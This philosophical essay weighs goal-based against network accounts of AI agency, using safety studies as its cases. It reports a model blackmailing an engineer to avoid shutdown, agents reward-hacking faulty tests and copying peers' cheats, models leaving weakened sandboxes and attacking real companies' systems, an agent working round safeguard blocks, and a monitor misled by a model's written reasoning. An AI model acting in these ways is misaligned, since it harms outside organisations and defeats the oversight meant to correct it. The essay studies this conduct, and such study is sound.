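Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and the comparison helps to explain what it means to "have" a goal. The earth pulls on every part of the moon, but physicists can treat the whole pull as acting at a single point, even though that point is not a physical object. Dennett reports that critics attacked the comparison from opposite sides. Peter Smith called centres of gravity useful simplifications that are strictly false, while Fred Dretske said he was a realist about them. Dennett did not much care whether such points exist in general, since he could define useless ones, such as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. Physicists take centres of gravity seriously because they help to represent real forces, and on his view goals deserve to be taken seriously for a similar reason.

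Not everyone who discusses the intentional stance accepts this much. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as human, describes the stance as a practical strategy "without any metaphysical implication". A reader who agreed could predict a model's every move from its supposed goals and still deny that it had goals. List counts the usefulness of attributing agency as at least good evidence that the agency is real. He would also count inconsistent answers to different users or prompts as evidence against a language model's agency. List's version is enough for someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database, because it treats successful prediction as a reason to take the goal seriously.

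The word "available" causes more trouble. Suppose a fisherman who knows no astronomy says that the sea wants its beach back and comes for it twice a day. He predicts the tides better than neighbours who guess. If we compare him only with them, the sea counts as having a goal until somebody notices that high water arrives about fifty minutes later each day.

Dennett's definition of a real pattern avoids this result, because a pattern can exist before anyone has thought of a description for it. The premise should therefore compare a goal attribution with every goal-free description of about the same length, whether or not anyone has found that description yet. Under this comparison, the fifty-minute rule is short enough to rule out the claim that the sea longs for the beach, but a complete record of a model's computations is far too long to rule out the claim that the model has a goal.

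Goal attributions remain provisional because nobody can check rivals that nobody has thought of. This applies especially to language models, because researchers disagree about whether the models have drives at all, as Smith and colleagues point out.

### Attribution as a social act

Sociologists who study how people grant things the status of agents could object that the premise assumes an uninvolved observer making a prediction. In practice, people who attribute goals to a product are often trying to sell or regulate it, and what they say affects what happens to it.

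A company has reasons to encourage users to attribute agency to its product. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes users' intentional stance as equally a source of great difficulty for language models and of their popularity. People talk more readily to something that seems to want to help them. Timaite and Castelle warn that the company can also blame "the agent" if the product does damage. Companies can also shape denials of agency. *AI and World Models* raises the suspicion that developers specifically trained most models to answer questions about their minds by saying that they only process language.

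Attributing goals to a system can also change it. Developers who think of their product as a colleague may give it longer tasks and wider permissions, and train it to keep going when it meets obstacles. An observer may then be able to predict the product much better by attributing goals to it. Language models also learn from what people write about AI, so a widespread belief that AI systems resist being switched off could become part of what the models imitate.

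Governments respond to such descriptions too. Bareis and Ackerl, who both worked on the review of existential-risk papers, write that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy and creating political "lock-in effects". In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

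A defender of the premise can reply that a prediction might be right no matter who makes it. A salesman who promises that an agent will persist until it has finished the job may care only about his commission and still be right. To test his claim, a researcher could write down beforehand what the agent will do if it has the goal and what it will do if a rival description is correct, and keep both predictions from the developers and the model until the test is over. That way, the salesman's motives could not affect the result.

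The envelope does not deal with attributions that became true before the test began because people made them. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. The rumour is then right about the failure, though it was wrong about the bank's condition when the rumour started. Similarly, if talk of agents leads developers to build one, the later product may have a goal that the earlier one lacked. The premise survives, but an explanation of how the product acquired its goal has to include the talk among the causes, which concedes a good deal to the sociologists.

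A successful prediction also does not decide who should pay for the damage. If a dog eats a neighbour's sausages, the neighbour may be right that the dog wanted them, but the dog's owner still owes him for them. The premise works only if people can say that a system has a goal without implying that it should take the blame. A company that shifts responsibility onto its agent relies on confusing having a goal with being to blame, and so does a critic who denies that the agent has a goal in order to keep the company responsible.

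### The blender and the apples

Some writers on AI risk say that they need goals only as a way to describe behaviour. Nate Soares of MIRI does so in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about its internal states. In an example he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

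Soares argues that this kind of wanting goes with the ability to complete long projects. Such projects run into surprises, and a system that changed targets after each one would never finish. To finish, a system must keep returning to the same target, and it may treat a person who tries to switch it off as one more obstacle. The target may differ from the one its developers intended. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to maximise their genetic fitness, but the later invention of birth control would have counted against that conclusion.

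Other researchers objected that this sense of wanting is too weak. Suppose a program repeatedly asks a language model how to get round the latest obstacle and carries out the answer. The combination could overcome many obstacles in pursuit of whatever the user had typed, then drop the project as soon as the user typed something else. Because it gives up on request, it poses no risk of takeover. A dangerous system would keep pursuing its target after the user withdrew it. The risk argument therefore requires a more persistent goal, but observers can still define that goal by what the system does.

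*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* challenges a different assumption, that advanced AI systems will have internal models of the world that resemble ours. It argues that without this assumption, we cannot tell whether they would pursue power. This is a fair objection to any argument that infers actions from goals alone. An AI with a very different model of the world might want something badly and never see how control over people would help. But the intentional stance always attributes beliefs together with desires, and Carlsmith's version of the risk argument already requires a system to understand power. The second premise should mention beliefs as well as goals.

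A reviewer writing below Soares's essay suggests that developers might build an AI's wants so that turning against people would not look attractive to it even in unfamiliar situations. Two systems with identical records so far could differ in this respect. The difference would eventually show in their behaviour, but possibly too late. So the premise correctly describes the claim in the risk argument, though the evidence for that claim may have to come partly from inside the system.

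### Network theorists who would refuse the offer

A network account is a pattern in Dennett's sense only if it is shorter than a list of everything that happened. Some network accounts easily meet this condition. "The token had too many powers, the API did not wait, and the backups sat beside the data" takes one line, and it also predicts that another customer with the same arrangement could lose everything to a careless script with no AI in it. Latour's ideal description keeps every actant and every detail, which makes it closer to the bit map that lists the colour of each dot, so the third premise fits an accident investigator's account better than Latour's.

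It also fits Callon and Law's view. Someone can agree with them that a capacity to act depends on its surroundings and still say that an agent was trying to clear a credential mismatch. But Latour attributed purposes only to institutions. If he is right, a chess program does not have the goal of winning, however well that goal predicts its moves, so his claim does not describe a second pattern alongside the goal.

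Timaite and Castelle reject the individual view of agency as incoherent and call the claim that such agency is increasing "nonsensical". They write that, under their own relational theory, language models are agents "but only for these researchers", meaning those who look for deception and scheming and so treat the models as agents. According to the reconciliation, if a model has a goal, that is true for everyone, including people who have never heard of the model. Timaite and Castelle cannot be right at one level of description if they claim that the other level makes no sense.

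A defender could answer that Timaite and Castelle deny agency, while the reconciliation asserts only goals. According to a symposium report by IVADO (2026), a Canadian AI research consortium, people who work on AI often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or much moral responsibility, while philosophers typically mean members of a moral and political community. Public discussion often confuses the two senses, as when people say that a program has "intentions". If Timaite and Castelle object only to this confusion, the reconciliation can accommodate their objection.

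One of their own examples supports the same conclusion. They compare a person walking, a person driving a car, and a person sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car, and say that flexibility and accountability vary across such cases. To describe how flexibility varies, they have to say how much of the steering the person does and how much the car does, which is very close to attributing capacities to individuals. But the answer does not justify their remark about deception researchers, whose claims about what the models would do are true or false whatever anyone means by "agent".

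### Power-seeking in *Thesis Eleven*

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), published online in June in the social theory journal *Thesis Eleven*, at first seems to reconcile the two accounts. It takes the idea of power-seeking from the literature on AI risk and redefines it in Latour's terms as a possible program of action for nonhuman things.

The article borrows from Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence but rejects it. It notes that his original statement never uses the term "power-seeking", although people who use the term usually rely on him. It describes his account as circular, with more-than-human entities performing more-than-human actions, much like the gods and demons of older prophecies. The article starts from two dictionary meanings of power rather than from his superintelligence. These are the ability to act or affect something strongly, and control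 over others. Something seeks power if it tends, alone or with other actors, to extend what it now does in ways that would increase either kind of power, whether or not it believes, wants or plans anything.

This changes Latour's theory as well as Bostrom's. Latour allowed no agency without observable traces, and power that something may gain later has not left any. The article proposes that traces of what a thing does now can also imply what it may do later. The proposal is partly a response to critics who say that actor-network theory has little to say about inequality and economic power. Investors in mining or drugs commit huge sums to discoveries that may never come, and an analyst who waits for traces will miss much of what motivates them. Under the new definition, a law that grows from a policy recommendation into a bill, an act and an amended act can seek power. So can missiles and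 submarines, as they "agitate" for more authority.

The article applies its account mainly to chatbots. Every chatbot is inferior to its planned successor, which will need more computing power and more text. People will have to write most of that text, because models trained repeatedly on their own output risk getting worse. The chatbot is therefore part of an arrangement that depends on keeping people in conversation. It speaks with authority, flatters its users, remembers what they said, and lets them choose its name and voice. The article cites American research in which people who used flattering chatbots thought them more moral and trustworthy than less flattering ones. Those people were also less likely to apologise for abusive behaviour or change it. Each conversation supplies new data and may deepen the user's dependence. The article places chatbots on the same continuum as a hammer,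 and calls its account preliminary.

This is a persuasive description of how the industry grows, but Bostrom's thesis is importantly different because it is about means. An agent would lose interest in resources that stopped serving its ends, whereas missiles lead to more missiles being built without working out that this would help.

A chatbot is a less obvious case. Suppose a user turns off conversation storage, so that the company can learn nothing from their chats. If the chatbot flattered people in order to collect data, it would have less reason to flatter this user. But it would probably flatter them as before, because the training that shaped its manner has not changed. The company, however, would soon react if all its users turned storage off. The goal of collecting data therefore probably predicts the company's behaviour much better than the chatbot's.

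The article and Bostrom therefore use the same word for different things when they describe a missile, or a chatbot by itself. They could be discussing the same thing if the description included the company too. A company adopts means to its ends, and instrumental convergence would help explain why companies with different aims all seek money, data and computing power. The article's definition allows for this, since actors can seek power in combination. But the article still attributes the program of action to the chatbot, along with a motive that probably belongs to the company.

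Both sides also worry that people will lose control over their future, and both have to argue from present behaviour to events that have not happened. The article drops Latour's rule for excluding speculation but offers no other test of whether a forecast is sound. Bostrom needs such a test too, and Thorstad argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking. An analyst on either side could start by predicting something that people can check soon, such as what a chatbot will do when flattery stops holding a user's attention.

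The article's treatment of current models is less careful. It discusses a simulation in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair. The model blackmailed the engineer to avoid being shut down. The article points out that the model could only resort to blackmail or accept its replacement, and that it could have drawn the words from human discussions of blackmail in its training data without having any motive. The scenario was artificial, which is a good reason not to generalise from it. The absence of a human motive matters less, because someone who runs such a model on a company's email wants to know when it will send a threat.

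The article also says that the available evidence suggests language models are poorly suited to solving open mathematical questions without human help. This claim was already out of date when the article appeared. A month earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in May 2026 in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

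The article cited models' supposed weakness in mathematics as a reason to treat fears about very capable AI as fantasy. That reason no longer holds now that models can prove theorems. Proving theorems does not show that a model seeks power under anyone's definition, and the article's own definition does not depend on mathematical ability.

### Three rhythms in a conifer

The general claim that two patterns can coexist seems safe. McAllister gives an example from botany, where researchers measure the light that evergreen needles reflect to estimate how active photosynthesis is. He describes three patterns in these measurements. One repeats daily, as pigments change into one another and balance photosynthesis against protection from the light. Another lasts a few days, as the needles hold more or less water in warm and cold spells. A third follows the seasons, as the proportions of two kinds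 of pigment shift. Nobody has to choose one of these as the real pattern.

On McAllister's reading, Ladyman and Ross would reject this premise, because their definition allows at most one real pattern in any set of data. The two accounts of AI might still satisfy this rule, since they are seldom based on the same data. One observer reads the log of an agent's commands, while another compares accidents at companies that use the same API. Both records cover the nine seconds of the PocketOS deletion but contain different data about it.

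McAllister's view makes the premise too easy to satisfy. If every pattern in the data is real, then so are the patterns astrologers find, and describing a real pattern does not count in favor of either account of AI. Reconciling the two accounts requires a standard between McAllister's and that of Ladyman and Ross. Dennett's is a reasonable candidate because it allows several patterns but requires each to shorten the description of the data.

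Botanists can subtract the seasonal pattern from their measurements of the conifer and study the daily pattern in what remains, but an investigator cannot subtract the token from the deletion in this way. The harm required both a token that powerful and an agent that used it in pursuit of its aim. Asking how much of the deletion came from the goal is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Both patterns can be real, but the people who study them cannot work entirely independently.

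### What each account expects to happen

In Dennett's best-known example of two real patterns, Brown and Jones each find one in Ella's behaviour but disagree about whether she will kill herself. The example therefore does not support the claim that the two accounts predict the same events.

In a footnote, Dennett describes the opposite case. Two people agree about everything a machine will do, but each interprets it as a different Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett says the question of which Turing machine it really is has no answer. Two people could similarly agree on every event in the PocketOS deletion, and on what would happen if someone repeated it, while one might call the deletion the agent's mistake and the other a fault in an API that did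 exactly what Railway had built it to do.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of disagreement people are having. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) explains such behaviour without attributing malign intent to the model. It draws on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who distinguished four ways in which people deal with one another: sharing as a group, deferring to authority, taking equal turns, and trading at a price. Blackmail combines the power to impose terms with a trade in which the blackmailer offers silence. Language models learn all these arrangements from human writing, including treaties and debt agreements in which the stronger party dictates the terms.

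Sornette and colleagues think that models cooperate by default because most of what people write about is cooperation. They expect coercion when a model holds damaging information, has few alternatives and faces a threat to its continued operation. They also expect training against such behaviour to be fragile under pressure. Someone who thinks the model wants to survive would also expect blackmail in that situation, so we cannot use Anthropic's result to decide between the two explanations.

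The two explanations might predict different behavior in a situation where blackmail is familiar but useless. Suppose the engineer has already left the company and can no longer affect the shutdown, and the model has been told this. A model that reproduces what people do in such scenes might send the threat anyway, whereas a model trying to survive would write to someone else. We cannot tell from the other four premises what current models would do, or whether the two explanations would make different predictions in many such cases.

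The conclusion that both accounts are right faces a problem whether or not the goal-based and network accounts differ about anything observable. If they never differ, they may be two vocabularies for one thing, unless they lead people to repair different faults. Nineteenth-century physicists likewise had two explanations of the electric current in a wire, one for when the wire moved past a magnet and another for when the magnet moved past the wire. McAllister recalls that their instruments showed no difference between the two cases, and that Einstein concluded in 1905 that there was only one phenomenon. If the goal-based and network accounts do differ, at least one of them will sometimes be wrong about what happens, and people will need to know when.

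### Three tests for relabelling

The reconciliation does more than relabel the disagreement if it specifies when to use each description, rules out something one side asserted, or yields a new prediction.

The argument gives some guidance about when to use each description. Someone responsible for an agent would look at its goal to predict what it will try next, because an agent can reach the same outcome by different means as the obstacles change. They would look at the network around it to estimate how much damage the attempt could do, because the same command can be harmless at one company and destroy a database at another. This advice is sound but not very original, since Crane used both descriptions in his post about PocketOS without relying on philosophy.

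The reconciliation does better at ruling out claims. If it is correct, Latour was wrong to reserve purposes for institutions, and Timaite and Castelle are wrong that language models are agents only for the researchers who treat them that way. Network theorists have to give up more than goal-based theorists, whose main writers never said that an agent's surroundings were irrelevant. This may explain why goal-based theorists tend to be the ones who propose the reconciliation. But they can no longer assume that a goal that predicts an agent's behavior well in one setting is its goal in every setting.

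Each side can already make its own predictions, so a new one would have to come from combining the two accounts. A defender of both accounts might predict that narrower access tokens will reduce the damage an agent does but not how often it attempts something destructive, and that retraining the agent will reduce the attempts even if its tokens remain broad. If agents with narrow tokens also made fewer attempts, their goals would depend on their surroundings more than this prediction allows.

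## Changing the model and changing its surroundings

Researchers can measure how much an agent's tendencies depend on its surroundings by changing either the model or the surroundings and keeping the other fixed. Suppose two companies each test two models as coding agents and count how often the agents attempt to delete something they shouldn't. The table gives three invented sets of results.

| What the attempts depend on | Model A, company 1 | Model A, company 2 | Model B, company 1 | Model B, company 2 |
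|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| The company | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| The combination | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the attempts depend only on the company, attributing a destructive goal to model A is a mistake. If they depend only on the model, the companies' tokens, rules and staff do not explain the attempts, though they may still explain how much damage follows. If only model A at company 1 makes many attempts, the model and the company both make a difference, and each account is right about one of them.

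Either side can explain away an unwelcome result. Someone who attributes a goal to model A can say that it has the same goal at both companies but different beliefs, or that the goal is limited to certain conditions, like that of the mouse that went to the cheese only in the kitchen. A change in behaviour therefore counts against the goal-based account only if an agent with that goal had no reason to act differently. A network theorist can say that the model is one of the actants, so replacing it changes the network too. That is true, but an account that fits every possible result predicts nothing. To make a prediction that could fail, the theorist has to say beforehand that the relations among the parts will matter more than which model is used.

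Campedelli (2025) comes close to taking that risk in *A Criminology of Machines*, which draws on actor-network theory to argue that criminologists should treat AI agents as participants in society. Campedelli expects some harmful behaviour to arise from the agents' interactions without anyone having programmed it.

### A wrong answer in the test file

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of expectation in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, writing down a design and predictions before each one. The agents ran on six commercial models, but four fifths of them used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One of the tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs.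 An agent that could not do the task as specified was supposed to stop and explain why.

Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer. This is a simple case of reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, where a program labelled everything that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

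However, the jump from 7% to 94% combines two changes, because the team instructions also included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was removed. A later experiment measured the effect of the cheats themselves by planting up to three in the record.

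| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So the results look most like the invented row in which behaviour depends on the combination of model and surroundings. Since gpt-5.6-luna so seldom cheats alone and Claude didn't cheat even when it could see an accepted cheat, neither the model nor the shared record seems to explain the cheating by itself.

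The difference between the companies' models may not be stable. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an older Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than an OpenAI model did. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but together they suggest that a single setup is a poor basis for ranking models by honesty.

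### What the cheating agents wanted

Much of this behaviour fits the goal of getting one's code accepted. An agent with that goal has reason to cheat once it learns that passing the visible tests is enough, and to copy a method that has already worked. It has less reason to copy a cheat that somebody has caught. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

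But 68% is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take a method from the record as well as permission, since no honest solution could pass. The goal of acceptance also does not easily explain why a note that the test was faulty cut copying by gpt-4.1 from 86% to 44%, since the note did not make the cheat any less likely to pass. That model seems to have given some weight to doing the job properly once it had a reason to distrust the test.

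An observer could keep the attribution by adding a second goal and a habit of imitation. By Dennett's standard, the longer description is justified only if it predicts better, and it probably does here, because it covers the labels, the note and the reviewer. But it would leave out the role of the "accepted" status, which a sociologist would want to include. A checking program grants this status, and agents sometimes gave it as their reason in writing: "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable".

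Vaid then planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, this time without labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may exist because cheating agents influenced their neighbours to cheat, rather than the reverse, so the planted records are better evidence of cause and effect.

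Outside an experiment, agents' own behaviour may also determine which influences they encounter. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents in which misbehaviour apparently spread through a message board. Agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so those who read it may have been the most willing to be persuaded. If so, an investigator who compared readers with non-readers would attribute to the network some misbehaviour that was due to the agents' existing dispositions.

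### A habit that lasted one conversation

To test whether agents would keep cheating without the record, Vaid gave them a second problem with nothing in it to copy. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The tendency carried over to the new task, as a goal-based account says a goal should, which contradicts any network account that predicts the cheating would stop once the record was cleared.

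The tendency did not transfer far. Both problems came up in a single conversation, so everything the agent had read and written was still in the model's input. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. On a second problem in the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Nobody could have found this tendency by examining the model's weights beforehand or by testing the model alone, because the weights never changed.

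So the tendency belonged to the model together with its conversation. Someone who draws the system boundary around the weights will say that the model never acquired a goal of getting round tests, while someone who includes the conversation can say that the agent acquired one and kept it for a while. The wider boundary gives better predictions for the second problem and suggests an easy remedy, starting a new conversation. Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats entered a shared memory or later models' training data. In that case a new conversation might not help.

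### Replacing the model

In a test Anthropic reported in November 2026, testers deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

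This is evidence of a difference between the models if all three had the same scenarios, tools and instructions, but the percentages alone can't establish that they did. Successive models also differ in so many ways that comparing them doesn't reveal which change in training made the difference. The newest model may also have been reacting to the test. As cheema notes, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But if Mythos 5.2 stayed inside the sandbox partly because it recognised a test, the 3.1% figure describes its behaviour when it thinks it is being tested.

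Anthropic offers an example of the opposite case, in which the same model has two sets of surroundings. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. If a safeguard blocks a request to Fable that Mythos would have carried out, that is not evidence that the two products have different goals.

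### Four tests that reached the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions did not specify which systems the exercise covered, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products.

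Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets that they mistook for part of the simulation. TechSpot quotes the company as blaming a "failure of operational security" but conceding that its models were not "perfectly aligned". The September assessment puts much more emphasis on the models' own behavior. It concludes that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they pursued the task recklessly. But it found no sign of any goal beyond the task, and no attempt at concealment.

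The evidence of biased reading is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each response it had received from outside systems, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated about 1% of them that way. So it could recognise the evidence, but it hardly ever did after hours of work on a plan that depended on the internet being fake. As in Vaid's experiments, the same weights behaved differently because of the text they were given.

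Next, the researchers edited the records of three incidents and let the models continue from the edited versions. When the surroundings were made to look more real just before Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan, the share of reruns in which it said the surroundings might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. Only stating outright that the target was on the public internet stopped the plan every time, and even then the model sometimes looked for a simulated target instead.

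Opus 4.7 already knew that it was dealing with a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. Its problem was that it assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. More evidence that the company was real had no effect. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was reading. An explicit prohibition stopped the interaction altogether.

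The intentional stance works well for Opus 4.7, which acted like an agent that cared about permission and wrongly believed it had been given it. Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because, as in the British AI Security Institute's test, its actions did not match what it said about its surroundings. The researchers did not make identical edits to every record, so they cannot say exactly how much the models differ. But they could not have found either pattern by testing the models only in the original surroundings.

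One result is hard to explain with any goal. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three steps since the reminder, it stopped in 40%. An agent that wanted to respect the limit would have no reason to care less about it after three steps. Anthropic calls the effect momentum, and an engineer could predict it from the design stance without mentioning a goal.

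### The same record, nine models

The researchers also held the surroundings fixed. They cut the records off just before a harmful step and had nine models continue from the same text. The table gives the share of attempts in which four of those models did not take that step.

| Model | Record of Mythos 5's incident | Record of a research model's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 23% | about 38% |
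| Opus 4.8 | about 80% | about 25% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% |

Replacing the model greatly changed what happened next in both records, which counts against the view that the misconfigured connection explains the behaviour. But Opus 5 was among the most restrained models in one record and among the least restrained in the other. "Tends to hold back" therefore describes Opus 5 poorly, though it describes Mythos 5.1 fairly well. Mythos 5.1 also held back in about 82% of attempts when it continued from the record of Opus 4.7.

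Each model continued for only one turn, usually from work that another model had begun. Anthropic also chose these moments because something had gone wrong in them, so the figures do not measure how often a model would get into such a situation by itself. In a simulated version of the exercise that began from scratch, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But an automated tester adapted the scenario as it went along to draw out bad behaviour, so the surroundings were not quite the same for each model.

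Mythos 5 also misbehaved where nobody had misconfigured anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the British institute's testers had deliberately given it internet access. The model therefore misbehaved in more than one setup, but the setups were fairly similar, since this was also a cybersecurity test without the usual safeguards.

### Locking the door and training the model

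A network account implies that the surroundings should be repaired. Anthropic believes that cutting the test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all of these incidents. Another repair is to let a model give up. The research model looked for other targets after its assigned one shut down. When researchers added a permitted way to end an impossible task, the model used it in every rerun, within four turns of discovering the shutdown. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but another configuration error kept the command from working.

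In teams of agents, the timing of a repair matters. Vaid found that an honest teammate's warning in the chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when nobody had labelled the cheat as accepted. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends withholding the label until the code passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings arrive before the label.

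On a goal-based account, the remedy is to change the model, and Anthropic has some evidence that this works too. It gave a copy of a half-trained Mythos 5 extra training on exercises such as impossible tasks, where it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that copy averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Training can also make a model's behavior worse. In a simulation of an attack on an outside company, none of eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tests did so in 38% of runs.

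Anthropic had early versions of the helpful exercises before it released Mythos 5, but left them out because they might have been making the model lazy and because its employees found the version without them much more usable. It now considers this a mistake. The case is a strong example for sociologists of technology, since the model's recklessness came partly from a company's judgment about what its customers would like. By the time of the incidents, though, the tendency was part of the model and could appear wherever people ran it. So an investigator may need to attribute a goal to the model to predict the next incident, and to study the network around the model to explain why it has that goal.

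The two kinds of repair also differ in whom they protect. Narrowing an access token protects only the company that does it, but it works against any model the company might use, including future ones. Better training protects every company that uses the model, even those that have never thought about their tokens.

Together, the two accounts suggested that restrictions would reduce the damage an agent does but not how often it attempts something destructive. Anthropic's experiments are a first, small test of this prediction. The company reran parts of the incidents with a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions and tells the agent why. Mythos 5 often tried to get round the block with a similar action, as predicted, but Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The premise that the two accounts always lead to the same predictions is therefore unsafe, because someone who knew only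 the restriction, or only the task both models were pursuing, would have been wrong about one of the models.

Because the block came with a reason, it may have changed what Opus 4.7 believed as well as what it could do. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run several models with blocks that give a reason and blocks that look like ordinary technical faults, and count the attempts, which was not done in any of these studies.

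A safeguard outside the model can still be influenced by what the model writes. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour, on the record of Mythos 5's incident. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the actions and their results, the system flagged about half.
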